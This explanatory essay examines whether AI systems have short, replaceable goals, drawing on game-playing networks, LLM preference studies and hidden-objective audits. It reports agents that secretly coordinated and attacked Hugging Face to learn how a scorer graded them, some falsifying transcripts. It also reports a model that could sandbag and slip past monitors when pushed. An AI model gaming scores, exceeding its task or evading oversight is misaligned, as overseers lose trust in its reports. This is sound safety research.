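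The network still looked ahead in these puzzles. Future moves affected the output in much the same way as before, and a probe could read the later move with up to 79 per cent accuracy. The network went wrong in its last layers, which increasingly favour safe play. Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000, the same adjustment led the network to solve 519 more puzzles but fail 129 that it had previously solved.

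The network was trained to imitate the results of a search, not to choose safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the 8,648 puzzles, it gave the right move an average of 93.1 per cent of the weight. The network had probably never seen these positions in training. It seems to have learned a preference for safe moves that helps in most games, and to have applied it in positions where it does harm.

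Leela's network has a second output, which estimates who will win. In 97.0 per cent of these puzzles, that output rated the position after the right move higher than the one after the move the network chose. A planner that aimed only to win would have chosen the move that led to the higher-rated position. To predict these mistakes, a person would need to know about the network's habit of safe play as well as the goal of winning.

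These three studies examined look-ahead, and none involved looking for a stored aim of winning or replacing it with another. Sandmann and colleagues' adjustment made the network play more boldly toward the same result. It is still unknown whether anyone could make its look-ahead serve a different aim, such as losing quickly.

### Search where shortcuts are few

Vendrov predicted that training would produce search mainly in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes. Sokoban fits this description well because habits are of limited use when each level has a new layout and one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

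The Sokoban network also avoids much of the computation that made Vendrov doubtful about search, because it doesn't have to divide its computing power between separate plans. The same filters extend every route on the board at once, and routes that overlap use the same computation for the squares they share. This works because Sokoban happens on a grid and a push affects only nearby squares. It is less obvious how a network could do the same for plans to run a business.

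Chess has far more patterns for a network to learn, and Leela's network relies on both patterns and look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead in puzzles they chose because a weaker network failed on them, and Vendrov's argument would lead us to expect look-ahead in such puzzles. The results don't show how much the network looks ahead in an ordinary game. Still, a strict version of Vendrov's view would not have predicted look-ahead in a network with only one pass through its layers.

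The cheese-seeking network would be the most direct test, since it was trained on randomised mazes, but Mini and colleagues did not look for a search in it. The three games involve different types of network and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of shortcuts. The DRC design may encourage planning because it repeats its layers, although Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a more conventional network that plays Sokoban. A better experiment would be to train one type of network on several versions of a game, from a few repeated layouts to a new one every time, and see when planning appears.

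These three small games show that a network can learn to plan without being given a planner, and a larger network could presumably do so too. It is much harder to judge from them how common this is in larger systems. The games also made the researchers' work easier, because each network had activations that matched particular squares on the board. Researchers looking for a plan to win a contract, or for the goal behind it, would have no board to match activations against.

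The games are less informative about replaceable goals. Wentworth expected replaceable goals to come from solving varied subproblems, but Sokoban's subproblems differ only in the positions of the boxes, targets and walls, and the planner accepts new targets only as new positions. None of these networks was trained to pursue a second kind of goal, so the lack of a place to insert one is weak evidence about systems that regularly receive different tasks.

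## What is known about goals in language-model agents

A user can ask a language model to plan a holiday, then to find a bug in a program, then to argue one side of a debate, and it usually switches at once. A language-model agent is a model that can also use tools, such as a web browser, and that keeps choosing actions until it has finished a task. A user can redirect such an agent by typing a different sentence, whereas an engineer who wanted the Sokoban network to keep boxes off the targets would have to change its parameters.

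### A goal that arrives in the prompt

Language-model agents offer some support for the view that capable systems combine a short goal with a general planner. The prompt states the goal, and the network supplies the planner and the world model. A 500-character prompt takes up 4,000 bits at eight bits per character, while a trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up 16 trillion bits. The same parameters serve every prompt, just as one planner served every target in the maze.

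A prompt can be this short partly because the model already has the concepts it needs. For example, "Book a sensible flight" relies on the model having learned that few people would change planes three times to save five pounds.

After OpenAI released its o-series models, which reason at length before they answer, Thane Ruthenis suggested that such models might come to rely on generating many attempts and discarding the bad ones. If so, anyone could retarget them by changing one compact element, either the prompt or whatever judged the attempts. Rohin Shah agreed that a new prompt would easily redirect systems of the near future, but said this had always been true of chatbots. He saw a great difference between a system that gets better results by thinking for longer and one with an explicitly represented goal that an engineer could replace. He seriously doubted that the first AIs to transform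 the world would have such a goal, and was unsure about later superintelligences.

Shah also pointed out that if prompts kept working this well up to superintelligence, alignment would turn out not to be a problem. Plans to retarget a system's search are meant for a system that pursues something its users did not ask for. A new prompt might change what such a system works on without changing its goal.

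A language model that does what it is told might be aiming to follow instructions or to get a high score from whatever grades its work, or it might have no aim that lasts from one prompt to the next. In Wentworth's terms, the prompt might set the outermost call of the model's planner, or only an inner one. Similarly, clients can easily get a builder to put up a school one year and a prison the next without learning whether he works for money, out of pride or to please whoever is watching. They might find out if he had a chance to save money by using thin concrete.

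Good performance on assigned tasks can't distinguish between these possibilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable, because a system with other aims may find it useful to behave well. Researchers have therefore studied what models choose when they have no task, how they fail, and what they do when a task and its instructions conflict.

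### Choices between five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a model's stated preferences fit a single utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models pairs of these events and asked which one each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options to get a probability for each choice.

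They gave every outcome x a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the probability of preferring x to y would be as close as possible to

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean 1 higher than y's and both variances are 1, for example, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models were also less likely to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Coin tosses would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent.

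Mazeika and colleagues also looked for signs that the utilities do more than summarise answers. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. This held even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with the candidates in a future election. In 20 invented scenarios, larger models tended to value a situation according to how likely it was to lead to a good ending. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones. Simple probes could predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations, and in larger models did so almost as well as the formula fitted to the choices.

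These findings concern coherence, and a coherent set of preferences can still take many bits to state. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a table of choices would take 124,750 bits. If the preferences contain no cycles, a ranking of the outcomes gives the same information in about 3,770 bits, but every new outcome makes the ranking longer. The fitted utility function has a mean and a variance for each outcome, or 1,000 numbers in all. The model would have a short goal only if a short rule could generate the ranking.

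Mazeika and colleagues found brief rules for parts of it. The value that a model placed on N units of some good often fitted the curve

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b,

so two numbers could replace a separate entry for each quantity. From such curves they worked out exchange rates between goods. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny any such preference if someone asked it directly. Anyone who relied on the model's own short account of its values would have missed this.

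The method of questioning may also have made the preferences look firmer than they are. A model that had to answer "A" or "B" had no option for "no preference". If it always chose "A", whatever the content, averaging over both orders would hide this habit and make the model look indifferent. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested models on survey questions about cultural values and found that the answers often changed with the format of the question.

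It is also unclear how far the preferences guide action. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility in just over 60 per cent of cases. This is a clear connection between the preferences and the answers, though far from a perfect one, and stating a choice does not show that a model would plan to act on it.

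As models from different developers got larger, their utilities became more similar. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the developers trained them on much of the same text. The models may therefore have learned common opinions about what is good without having goals of their own. Mazeika and colleagues nonetheless think the preferences are too well organised to be mere imitation. In one experiment, they changed a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new scenarios. This suggests that many preferences can change together, though it doesn't show that the model stores them in one place.

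### Effort on a goal that someone else has set

If the prompt supplies the goal, researchers can ask how fully a model pursues it. Most formal measures of goal-directedness give a low score to an agent that tries hard and fails. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability. Their score is

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_full − R_random),

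where R_actual is the model's average result, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_full is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so two random ones average 15 centimetres together. Suppose a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17 centimetres, but its towers average 16.5. It has gained 1.5 of the 2 centimetres it could have gained over random choice, so it scores 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring allows.

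To estimate R_full, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. For example, they asked a model to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how well the model would do on the whole task if it always measured with that accuracy. Other tasks required it to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers despite random interference, or to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

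In tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they appeared to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring. The difference was too small for the researchers to be certain of it.

The most common failure was taking too few measurements. A single reading of an 8-centimetre block is typically wrong by about 0.8 centimetres, while the average of 16 readings is typically wrong by about 0.2. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. One of its readings was 11.32 centimetres, more than the height of any block. Telling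 Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still performed well below its capability.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that effort is a fairly stable property of a model. But Everitt and colleagues measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model that stopped measuring early would get the same score whether it made little effort or was pursuing another aim, such as giving the brief answers that its developers had rewarded. The researchers also left out models that reason at length, because these often invented the results of their own actions, so the figures may have little bearing on the agents of 2026.

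### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

A system with the wrong goal should go wrong in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask whether capable models fail by pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. They gave a model the same problem at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

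Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. One measure of incoherence is the variance divided by the total error.

Suppose an agent has to write a program that passes four tests. If it fails the fourth test every time, its error is 1/4, all of it bias, and its incoherence (the share of error due to variance) is 0. Another agent fails one test at random each time. Its error is also 1/4, but it passes each test three-quarters of the time, so its squared bias is (1/4)², or 0.0625. The other 0.1875 is variance, so its incoherence is 75 per cent.

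Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of various sizes on problems that included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The models were more incoherent on problems that led them to reason for longer or take more actions. This could be because harder problems take longer, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same problem. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, even though they were about as successful as the shorter ones.

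Larger models were not always more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, incoherence fell with size on easy questions from a general-knowledge test and tended to rise, though unevenly, on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it steadily.

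From these results, they expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a bad goal. This inference is less direct than it may seem, because the measure shows how consistent a system's results are, and any inconsistency could come from its goal, its planning or its knowledge. An archer with shaky hands may miss in every direction while aiming at the centre of the target each time, so her error is all variance even though her goal is clear. The maze agent with memorised arrows stores no goal, but it makes the same mistake every time after a wall moves, so its error is all bias.

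Incoherence is also a ratio, so it can rise even as a model becomes more reliable. If a model's squared bias falls from 0.20 to 0.02 and its variance falls from 0.20 to 0.08, its incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent, although its total error is a quarter of what it was.

Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a language model is a system that moves from state to state as it writes, and that almost none of all such systems exactly optimise one fixed objective. But training doesn't select systems at random, and a system that pursues an objective only approximately could still be very effective. They also found that averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers but doesn't change bias. They doubt that averaging would help an agent whose actions can't be undone. An agent that checked its work as it went might still correct many of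 its errors.

The researchers acknowledge that their problems all had clear correct answers and that the training objectives probably suited them well. If developers reward the wrong thing, bias could become the main source of error as models improve, because a more capable model gets closer to what its training rewarded. The researchers therefore consider it more important to study badly chosen rewards.

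### A planned rhyme and a planted objective

Researchers have also looked inside language models for plans. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended with "grab it". The model completed the couplet with a line that ended in "starving rabbit". Before it wrote the first word of that line, its activations represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote one that ended in "green" and adjusted the earlier words so that the sentence made sense.

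The model had therefore chosen a word in advance and written towards it, and the researchers could change that word. This is retargeting on a very small scale, similar to marking a new target in Sokoban. The model's broader aim of writing a sensible line that fits the prompt stayed the same, and the experiment does not show whether the model has any goal beyond the poem.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a goal and asked others to find it. They trained the model on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to these documents, reward models have 52 odd preferences, for example for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model further, rewarding it for acting on most of these preferences. The model also acted on preferences that this further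 training had left out.

In this example, the short goal "do whatever reward models are said to like" predicts the new habits, which a list of the habits rewarded in training would not have predicted. To make that prediction, an observer also needs to know what the documents claimed, and that knowledge takes much longer to state than the goal.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. In later work, Anthropic researchers gave the same problem to automated investigators built from language models. A single investigator usually failed to find the underlying cause, but combining the results of many investigations improved the success rate.

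These results show that a language model can have a short objective that explains a wide range of its behaviour, and that people can sometimes find it. They don't show how often ordinary training produces such an objective. The teams also knew there was an objective to find, but someone who finds none in an ordinary model can't be sure whether it has none or they missed it.

### Why the agents broke into Hugging Face

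In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them computer security exercises and meant to keep them apart, but they had found a way to exchange messages. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes their reasons in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files.

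They concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to find out how an automated scorer graded the exercises, and less by a wish to steal answers. Part of the evidence is the agents' situation. Many had exercises that could not be solved in the intended way, and were confident of this. They had also worked out how to produce the data that counted as proof of success, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject this proof if they had obtained it improperly. Stolen solutions would therefore have been of little use to them, while details of the scorer could have helped them pass.

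The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check their transcripts. OpenAI had set up no such check, so they could have passed by submitting what they already had. An observer who knew this and saw only their actions might have concluded that they were not trying to pass. Their written reasoning showed the false belief that explained their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is easier when an agent writes down its beliefs, as long as what it writes reflects how it makes decisions.

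METR had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each agent's reasons for joining, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
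| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysts had to pick one main reason for each agent, they chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR warns that these two reasons were often hard to tell apart, because an agent could study records of other attempts to learn about the scorer. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and simply hoped to find something worth sharing.

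METR presents these figures as tentative. Its staff did not have time to check the labels carefully. The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also supplied about 5 per cent of the agents involved. They made mistakes and often accepted an agent's own view of its conduct too readily. METR found no sign that they had lied, but could not rule it out. Most transcripts also had small gaps, and agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of transcripts. The exact proportions are therefore much less certain than the claim that the agents cared about the scorer, which is well supported by their situation and messages as well as the labels.

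The short goal "get a passing score" explains much of what these agents did over several days. It conflicts with their instruction to use only the intended method. Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task, but very few held back for that reason. The prompt therefore set the exercise but did not fully control what the agents pursued. Still, the score may have mattered to them only because the instructions said that agents using other methods would fail.

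Other parts of their behaviour don't fit this goal so well. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. One, which had a large budget left, hesitated but decided that its own chances were already close to zero. This could be a single goal giving way to generosity once the agent had little to lose, or a separate inclination to cooperate. A researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to work together in some settings, but METR did not investigate whether this was the cause. Agents also observed limits that a pure score-seeker would have ignored. One refused to let another email a stranger for access to data because this would be social engineering, and the other complied.

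About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one model, so most of the differences between them came from their tasks, their budgets, what they had read and chance. A full account of what each agent would do has to include much of this as well as a goal. Hundreds of agents worked for days towards an end that nobody had intended, which fits Hägele and colleagues' warning about badly chosen rewards better than the expectation that failures will resemble industrial accidents. One incident can't show which kind of failure is more common, and METR did not study how training had produced this behaviour or whether the same agents would seek high scores in other kinds of work.

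### Short goals, coherence and planning

The most direct evidence about short goals comes from the model to which Marks and colleagues gave one, and from the Hugging Face agents, whose conduct fits one fairly well in a single kind of exercise. Mazeika and colleagues measured the coherence of preferences, which could be perfect even in a system whose ranking of outcomes had no short summary. Hägele and colleagues measured the coherence of results, and Everitt and colleagues measured how steadily a model pursues a goal it has been given. The rhyming couplet and the ease with which a prompt redirects a model are evidence only of planning ability, because a system with a fixed aim of its own and a system with none could both plan well for whatever a user asked.

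None of these studies shows or rules out that a leading model pursues one short goal across unrelated prompts. A direct test would give the same model many kinds of tasks, in each of which it could score higher by ignoring the user's instructions. If "get a high score" predicted its choices in all of them better than the prompts did, that would be good evidence of a short standing goal. If predicting its choices well required a different rule for each kind of task, the list of rules might make up most of the policy.

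## Whether a short goal could be read and judged

A goal that is short in a model's own terms may be long for the person checking it. Suppose a leading model pursues one goal whatever the prompt, and in the model's terms that goal is a single concept that takes 20 bits to pick out. A person who has the same concept needs only its name, but anyone else needs a definition in terms they know, which might take ten million bits.

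### Goals that refer to someone else's concepts

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, approaches this difficulty from the opposite side, asking how an AI could learn what people value when they define their values with concepts from their own world models. He imagines a simplified person whose world model consists of variables linked by cause and effect, and who acts to maximise her expected utility. She observes a few variables directly, such as the light reaching her eyes. Most, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, are latent, meaning she has to infer them. Her utility depends mainly on the latent ones. For example, she wants other people to be happy, rather than merely to look happy to her.

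The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, in the world or in another agent's world model corresponds to each latent variable. "Tree" probably has a counterpart in any good world model, because trees form a repeating pattern and examining one tells you about others. "Ghost" probably has none, and if a woman wants the ghosts of her ancestors to be happy, nobody can translate her goal exactly for a listener whose world model contains no ghosts.

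The argument holds whichever of the two parties is human. An AI's goal might refer to a pattern people have never noticed, or to something that doesn't exist because the AI's world model is wrong. If Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is correct, most of the AI's concepts will have human counterparts. A counterpart seems more likely for everyday concepts like trees than for concepts from sciences people haven't yet developed.

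Asking the AI about its goal would not avoid the problem. Suppose an eighteenth-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat asks a modern visitor whether animals have souls. The visitor could spend hours replacing the idea of a soul with modern ideas about suffering and moral status, or he could say yes or no. The short answer may be more helpful, but it depends on his guess about what the altruist wants to know. Similarly, if a person asks a very advanced AI whether its goal includes human welfare, an honest answer may depend on the AI's guess about what the person wants to know.

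### Five symptoms and one word

Abram Demski, from whom Wentworth took the problem's name, later used depression as an example. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and other symptoms. But Demski notes that many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other. An AI with this more detailed model might have no variable for depression.

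Suppose a medical AI tracks whether a patient has each of five symptoms: low mood, poor sleep, loss of appetite, tiredness and poor concentration. Its goal is to remove certain symptoms, and almost every patient in its training data had all five or none. A checker sees that the goal scores patients with no symptoms well and patients with all five badly, so she writes down "end depression". But the goal could be to remove any one or more of the five symptoms, which makes 31 possible goals, and all of them would score those two kinds of patient the same way. These goals can differ on the other 30 combinations of symptoms.

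If the AI's goal covers only mood, sleep and appetite, a drug that cures problems with those three fully achieves it, even if the drug leaves patients exhausted and unable to concentrate. The checker's description was accurate for nearly every patient in the data. Her own concept of depression may not determine whether the new patients are still depressed.

She could state this goal exactly by learning the AI's five variables, but a real model might have far more than anyone can keep in mind. Demski suggests that people may not need a translation. Someone could come to believe that an AI's estimates about depression are more accurate than her own, just as she might defer to a psychiatrist who had won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of the illness. This is a sensible way to use an expert, but it gives up much of the advantage of reading a goal. She trusts the psychiatrist largely because his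 treatments work and other experts respect him, and the equivalent for an AI would be a long record of good behaviour.

In a comment on *The Pointers Problem*, Demski said that people may need to know an AI's beliefs as well as its goal. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese, a person who doesn't trust that belief may reject its plans even if she has the same goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted on a false belief about how the scorer worked, so knowing that their goal was to get a passing score would not have been enough to predict the attack.

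### Final goals, subgoals and other people's goals

A checker also has to distinguish the agent's final goal from its subgoals. If an agent driving to Seattle is planning the leg to Sacramento, an engineer who reads its current target could mistake Sacramento for its final destination.

To find out whether an agent heading for Sacramento wants to be there or is only passing through on the way to Seattle, a researcher could make it believe that a faster route to Seattle ran through Nevada. An agent bound for Seattle should then drop Sacramento, while an agent that wanted to be in Sacramento should still go there. The test is harder to apply to subgoals that help with almost any goal, such as getting money or computing power, because the researcher would have to convince the agent that money, for example, was useless, which would contradict much of what it knew. An agent may also store subgoals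 that come up often, and it could keep pursuing one after the reason for it is gone, as people sometimes keep saving long after they have enough.

Even the right goal may never appear in full while an agent is working. Wentworth points out that an agent can maximise its utility without ever calculating it, because the agent only has to know how its actions would change that utility. Suppose an agent's utility is the sum of the scores of 1,000 towns, and it is choosing between two plans that affect only one town. It can compare that town's score under each plan and ignore the other 999. An engineer who recorded every activation during this decision might think that the agent cared only about that town.

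A commenter on Wentworth's retargeting proposal raised another difficulty, the "first-person problem". Researchers can find where a network represents cats by showing it pictures of cats and seeing which activations respond. They can't find the network's own wish for a cat this way, because no picture shows it.

Language models also represent many goals that aren't their own. A model reading a crime novel has to keep track of what the thief wants, and it may also represent the goals its developers hope it has or the goals journalists think AIs have. If a probe detects "steal the diamonds", the model might have that goal or might only represent it as someone else's. Overwriting the representation and watching for a change in behaviour doesn't fully settle which, because if the model is writing the thief's next line, changing its representation of the thief's goal will also change what it writes.

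Researchers have mostly avoided this problem by studying cases in which they knew the right answers. They could train probes on the Sokoban agent, for example, because they could see where each box later went. Nobody has such answers for the final goals of language models, except for models that researchers deliberately gave an objective, as in the hidden-objective audits. A method that works on those models may not work on goals that training produces by accident.

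An agent might also hide its goal. Another commenter on the retargeting proposal warned that a deceptive agent would try to obscure its aims, so the tools would have to be good enough that it couldn't fool them. A commenter replied that developers could run the tools almost continuously from the start of training, to see a bad goal before the agent learned to hide it, but admitted that this seemed terribly expensive. It would also work only if the goal formed before the agent could hide it. Ruthenis expects explicit goals to form late, once an agent has a rich world model, and by then that model might include the fact that people were inspecting the agent.

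### What models write down

Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. METR relied on this to understand the Hugging Face attack. But in mid-2025, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues helped write a paper that called this method a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents, as Gizmodo recalled in its coverage of GPT-6 Astra.

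OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September 2026, had lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that observers were less able to detect misbehaviour from its reasoning. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote and less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. It also sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI called the drop in monitorability "substantial" and found it at most lengths of output.

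OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade its monitors. The company had seen no evidence that Astra concealed messages in ordinary-looking text, so it thought the risk might be mostly confined to tasks that require little reasoning. Astra also behaved better than Sol in other tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misconduct.

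These results are compatible, because a model can behave better and still be harder to read. But if the flags depended partly on what the models wrote, a model that revealed less would receive fewer flags for the same conduct. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their chains of thought.

Astra's design could make such methods more important. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. Several AI safety experts feared that other companies would take this technique further, until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning steps. Looping is also relevant to whether networks learn to search, because it removes the need for a separate copy of the search routine at each stage. A looped transformer could therefore use a more compact search routine without having to write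 down the steps. If so, looping would make a general planner more likely and its workings harder to see.

### Consequences that nobody can work out

A checker who understands every word of a goal still has to work out what the agent would do to achieve it. Working out what follows from a statement can be hard even for one as short as Vendrov's rule, which halves an even number and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1. Nobody has proved the Collatz conjecture, which is that repeatedly applying this rule reaches 1 from every starting number. *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture* (Evans, 2026) introduces the conjecture with a remark by the mathematician Paul Erdős: "Mathematics may not be ready for such problems."

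Mathematicians can prove things about many starting numbers at once without being able to predict the result for a particular one. ProofAtlas, a website for mathematical research by AI agents, lists a September 2026 manuscript with a claimed proof that, below any large enough limit, at least a fixed fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 × ln(n) steps. A computer has checked the proof, but the site's review is still open. That bound is about 34 steps for both 26 and 27, but the rule takes 10 steps from 26 and 111 from 27. The theorem doesn't identify which numbers exceed the bound, so anyone who needs to know about 27 has to run the rule.

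The comparison with goals is imperfect because the 3n + 1 rule is a policy. It gives the next step without specifying 1 as a goal. Suppose instead that a player wants to reach 1 and can either halve an even number or subtract 1 from any number. From 27, she could go to 26, 13, 12, 6, 3, 2 and 1. Anyone who knows her aim can predict, without working out her route, that she will get there. This is the strongest reply to the worry about unforeseen consequences. A passenger uses the same reasoning to predict that his friend will get him to the airport. The reasoning requires the player to be good at pursuing her aim and to know the rules.

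However, the prediction covers only what the goal mentions. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank them. People give low ranks to worlds where they see mass graves, which appear mostly in pictures of news broadcasts. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings to stay out of the news.

The AI's goal could then be "make the world one that people rank highly when they see pictures of it", which might seem harmless to a checker who read it quickly. Suppose that stopping a massacre and keeping it out of the news would each improve the ranking by the same amount, but the second takes a hundredth of the resources. A good planner would suppress the news and use the remaining resources to improve the ranking in other ways. A worse planner might never think of this, so the same goal is more dangerous in a more capable AI.

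The AI could ask people to judge its proposed actions instead of the pictures. Wentworth replies that people would need to foresee the effects of those actions, which requires accurate world models and a lot of thought. They might not even have the concepts to describe an action, just as a premodern thinker could not have assessed a plan that involved genetic engineering. Reading the goal was also supposed to spare people the work of judging actions.

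Stuart Armstrong has proposed the more hopeful hypothesis that any terrible outcome has some flaw an AI could explain to people, leading them to reject the outcome. If he is right, a second AI could look for objections to a plan, and the checker would only have to understand them. Nobody has proved the hypothesis, and some objections might be too hard for any available AI to find.

### Rejecting a goal and approving one

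A checker can easily reject some goals. If she finds "fill the universe with squiggles", she doesn't need to know how the AI would do it, because it's enough that a good planner would pursue one unacceptable result. But to approve a goal, she has to be confident about everything it leaves out. Reading goals could therefore help developers catch some dangerous systems and retrain them, even if it could never show that a system was safe. How much it would help depends on how often bad goals look bad, and the goal about pictures might pass.

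A goal can leave less out if it refers to people's wishes. Demski describes an AI that aims to cooperate with what people want before it knows much about what that is. This goal could be far shorter than a full account of human values, and many people would approve of it. How well the AI served them would then depend largely on what it believed they wanted. Demski also warns that such an AI might change people's values to make them easier to satisfy. One proposal is that the AI serve people's wishes as they are when it acts, so that it gains nothing by changing them. The AI's aims would then shift whenever people changed their minds, so a checker would have to approve of a goal whose content she couldn't know in advance.

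### Checking behaviour without finding a goal

If a checker can't find a goal, or doesn't trust her reading of it, she may still be able to check a narrower property of the agent's behaviour. Suppose the maze agent with memorised arrows must never enter row five, column five. She can look at the arrows in the four neighbouring cells. If none points into the forbidden cell, an agent that starts elsewhere will never enter it. This holds even when walls move, because the arrows stay the same. The factored agent is harder to check for this property, because if a corridor closes and someone corrects its map, its new shortest route might go through the forbidden cell.

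So this property is easier to verify for an agent without a stored goal than for one with a very short goal. But the check doesn't show that the agent will reach anywhere useful, or that the other cells are safe. It also assumes that the agent always moves where its arrow points, which might be false on a slippery floor.

A large network has too many possible inputs to check one at a time, so a guarantee would require a mathematical proof that covers them all. A checker might not have to understand the proof. In late 2026, specialists in computer-checked mathematics certified an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that mathematicians are divided over what such proofs are worth when no person has read them in full. A safety checker may be satisfied to know that a theorem is true,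 even without the explanation many mathematicians want.

She would still have to check that the proof was about the right statement. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models sometimes replace a statement with one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are equivalent. The checking program can also be wrong. In July 2026, the developers of Lean (2026), a widely used program for checking proofs, fixed a bug that would have let a malicious program get any statement accepted as a theorem. This would matter a lot if the system under examination had written the proof and had a reason to cheat.

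The property also has to be precise enough to prove. A computer can check "The agent never connects to an address outside this list". To prove "The agent never harms anyone", someone would first have to define harm, and people's concept of harm may not match any variable in the computer's description of the world. The pointers problem therefore arises here too, even though nobody is trying to read the agent's goal.

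Where no proof is available, developers must rely on tests. Suppose an agent completed 54,000 tasks without breaking a particular rule. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, its failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 18,000, or roughly 55 failures a day if the agent did a million tasks a day. This estimate assumes that later tasks resemble the tested ones and that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. OpenAI's finding that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, at least when testers pushed it to, makes the second assumption less reliable.
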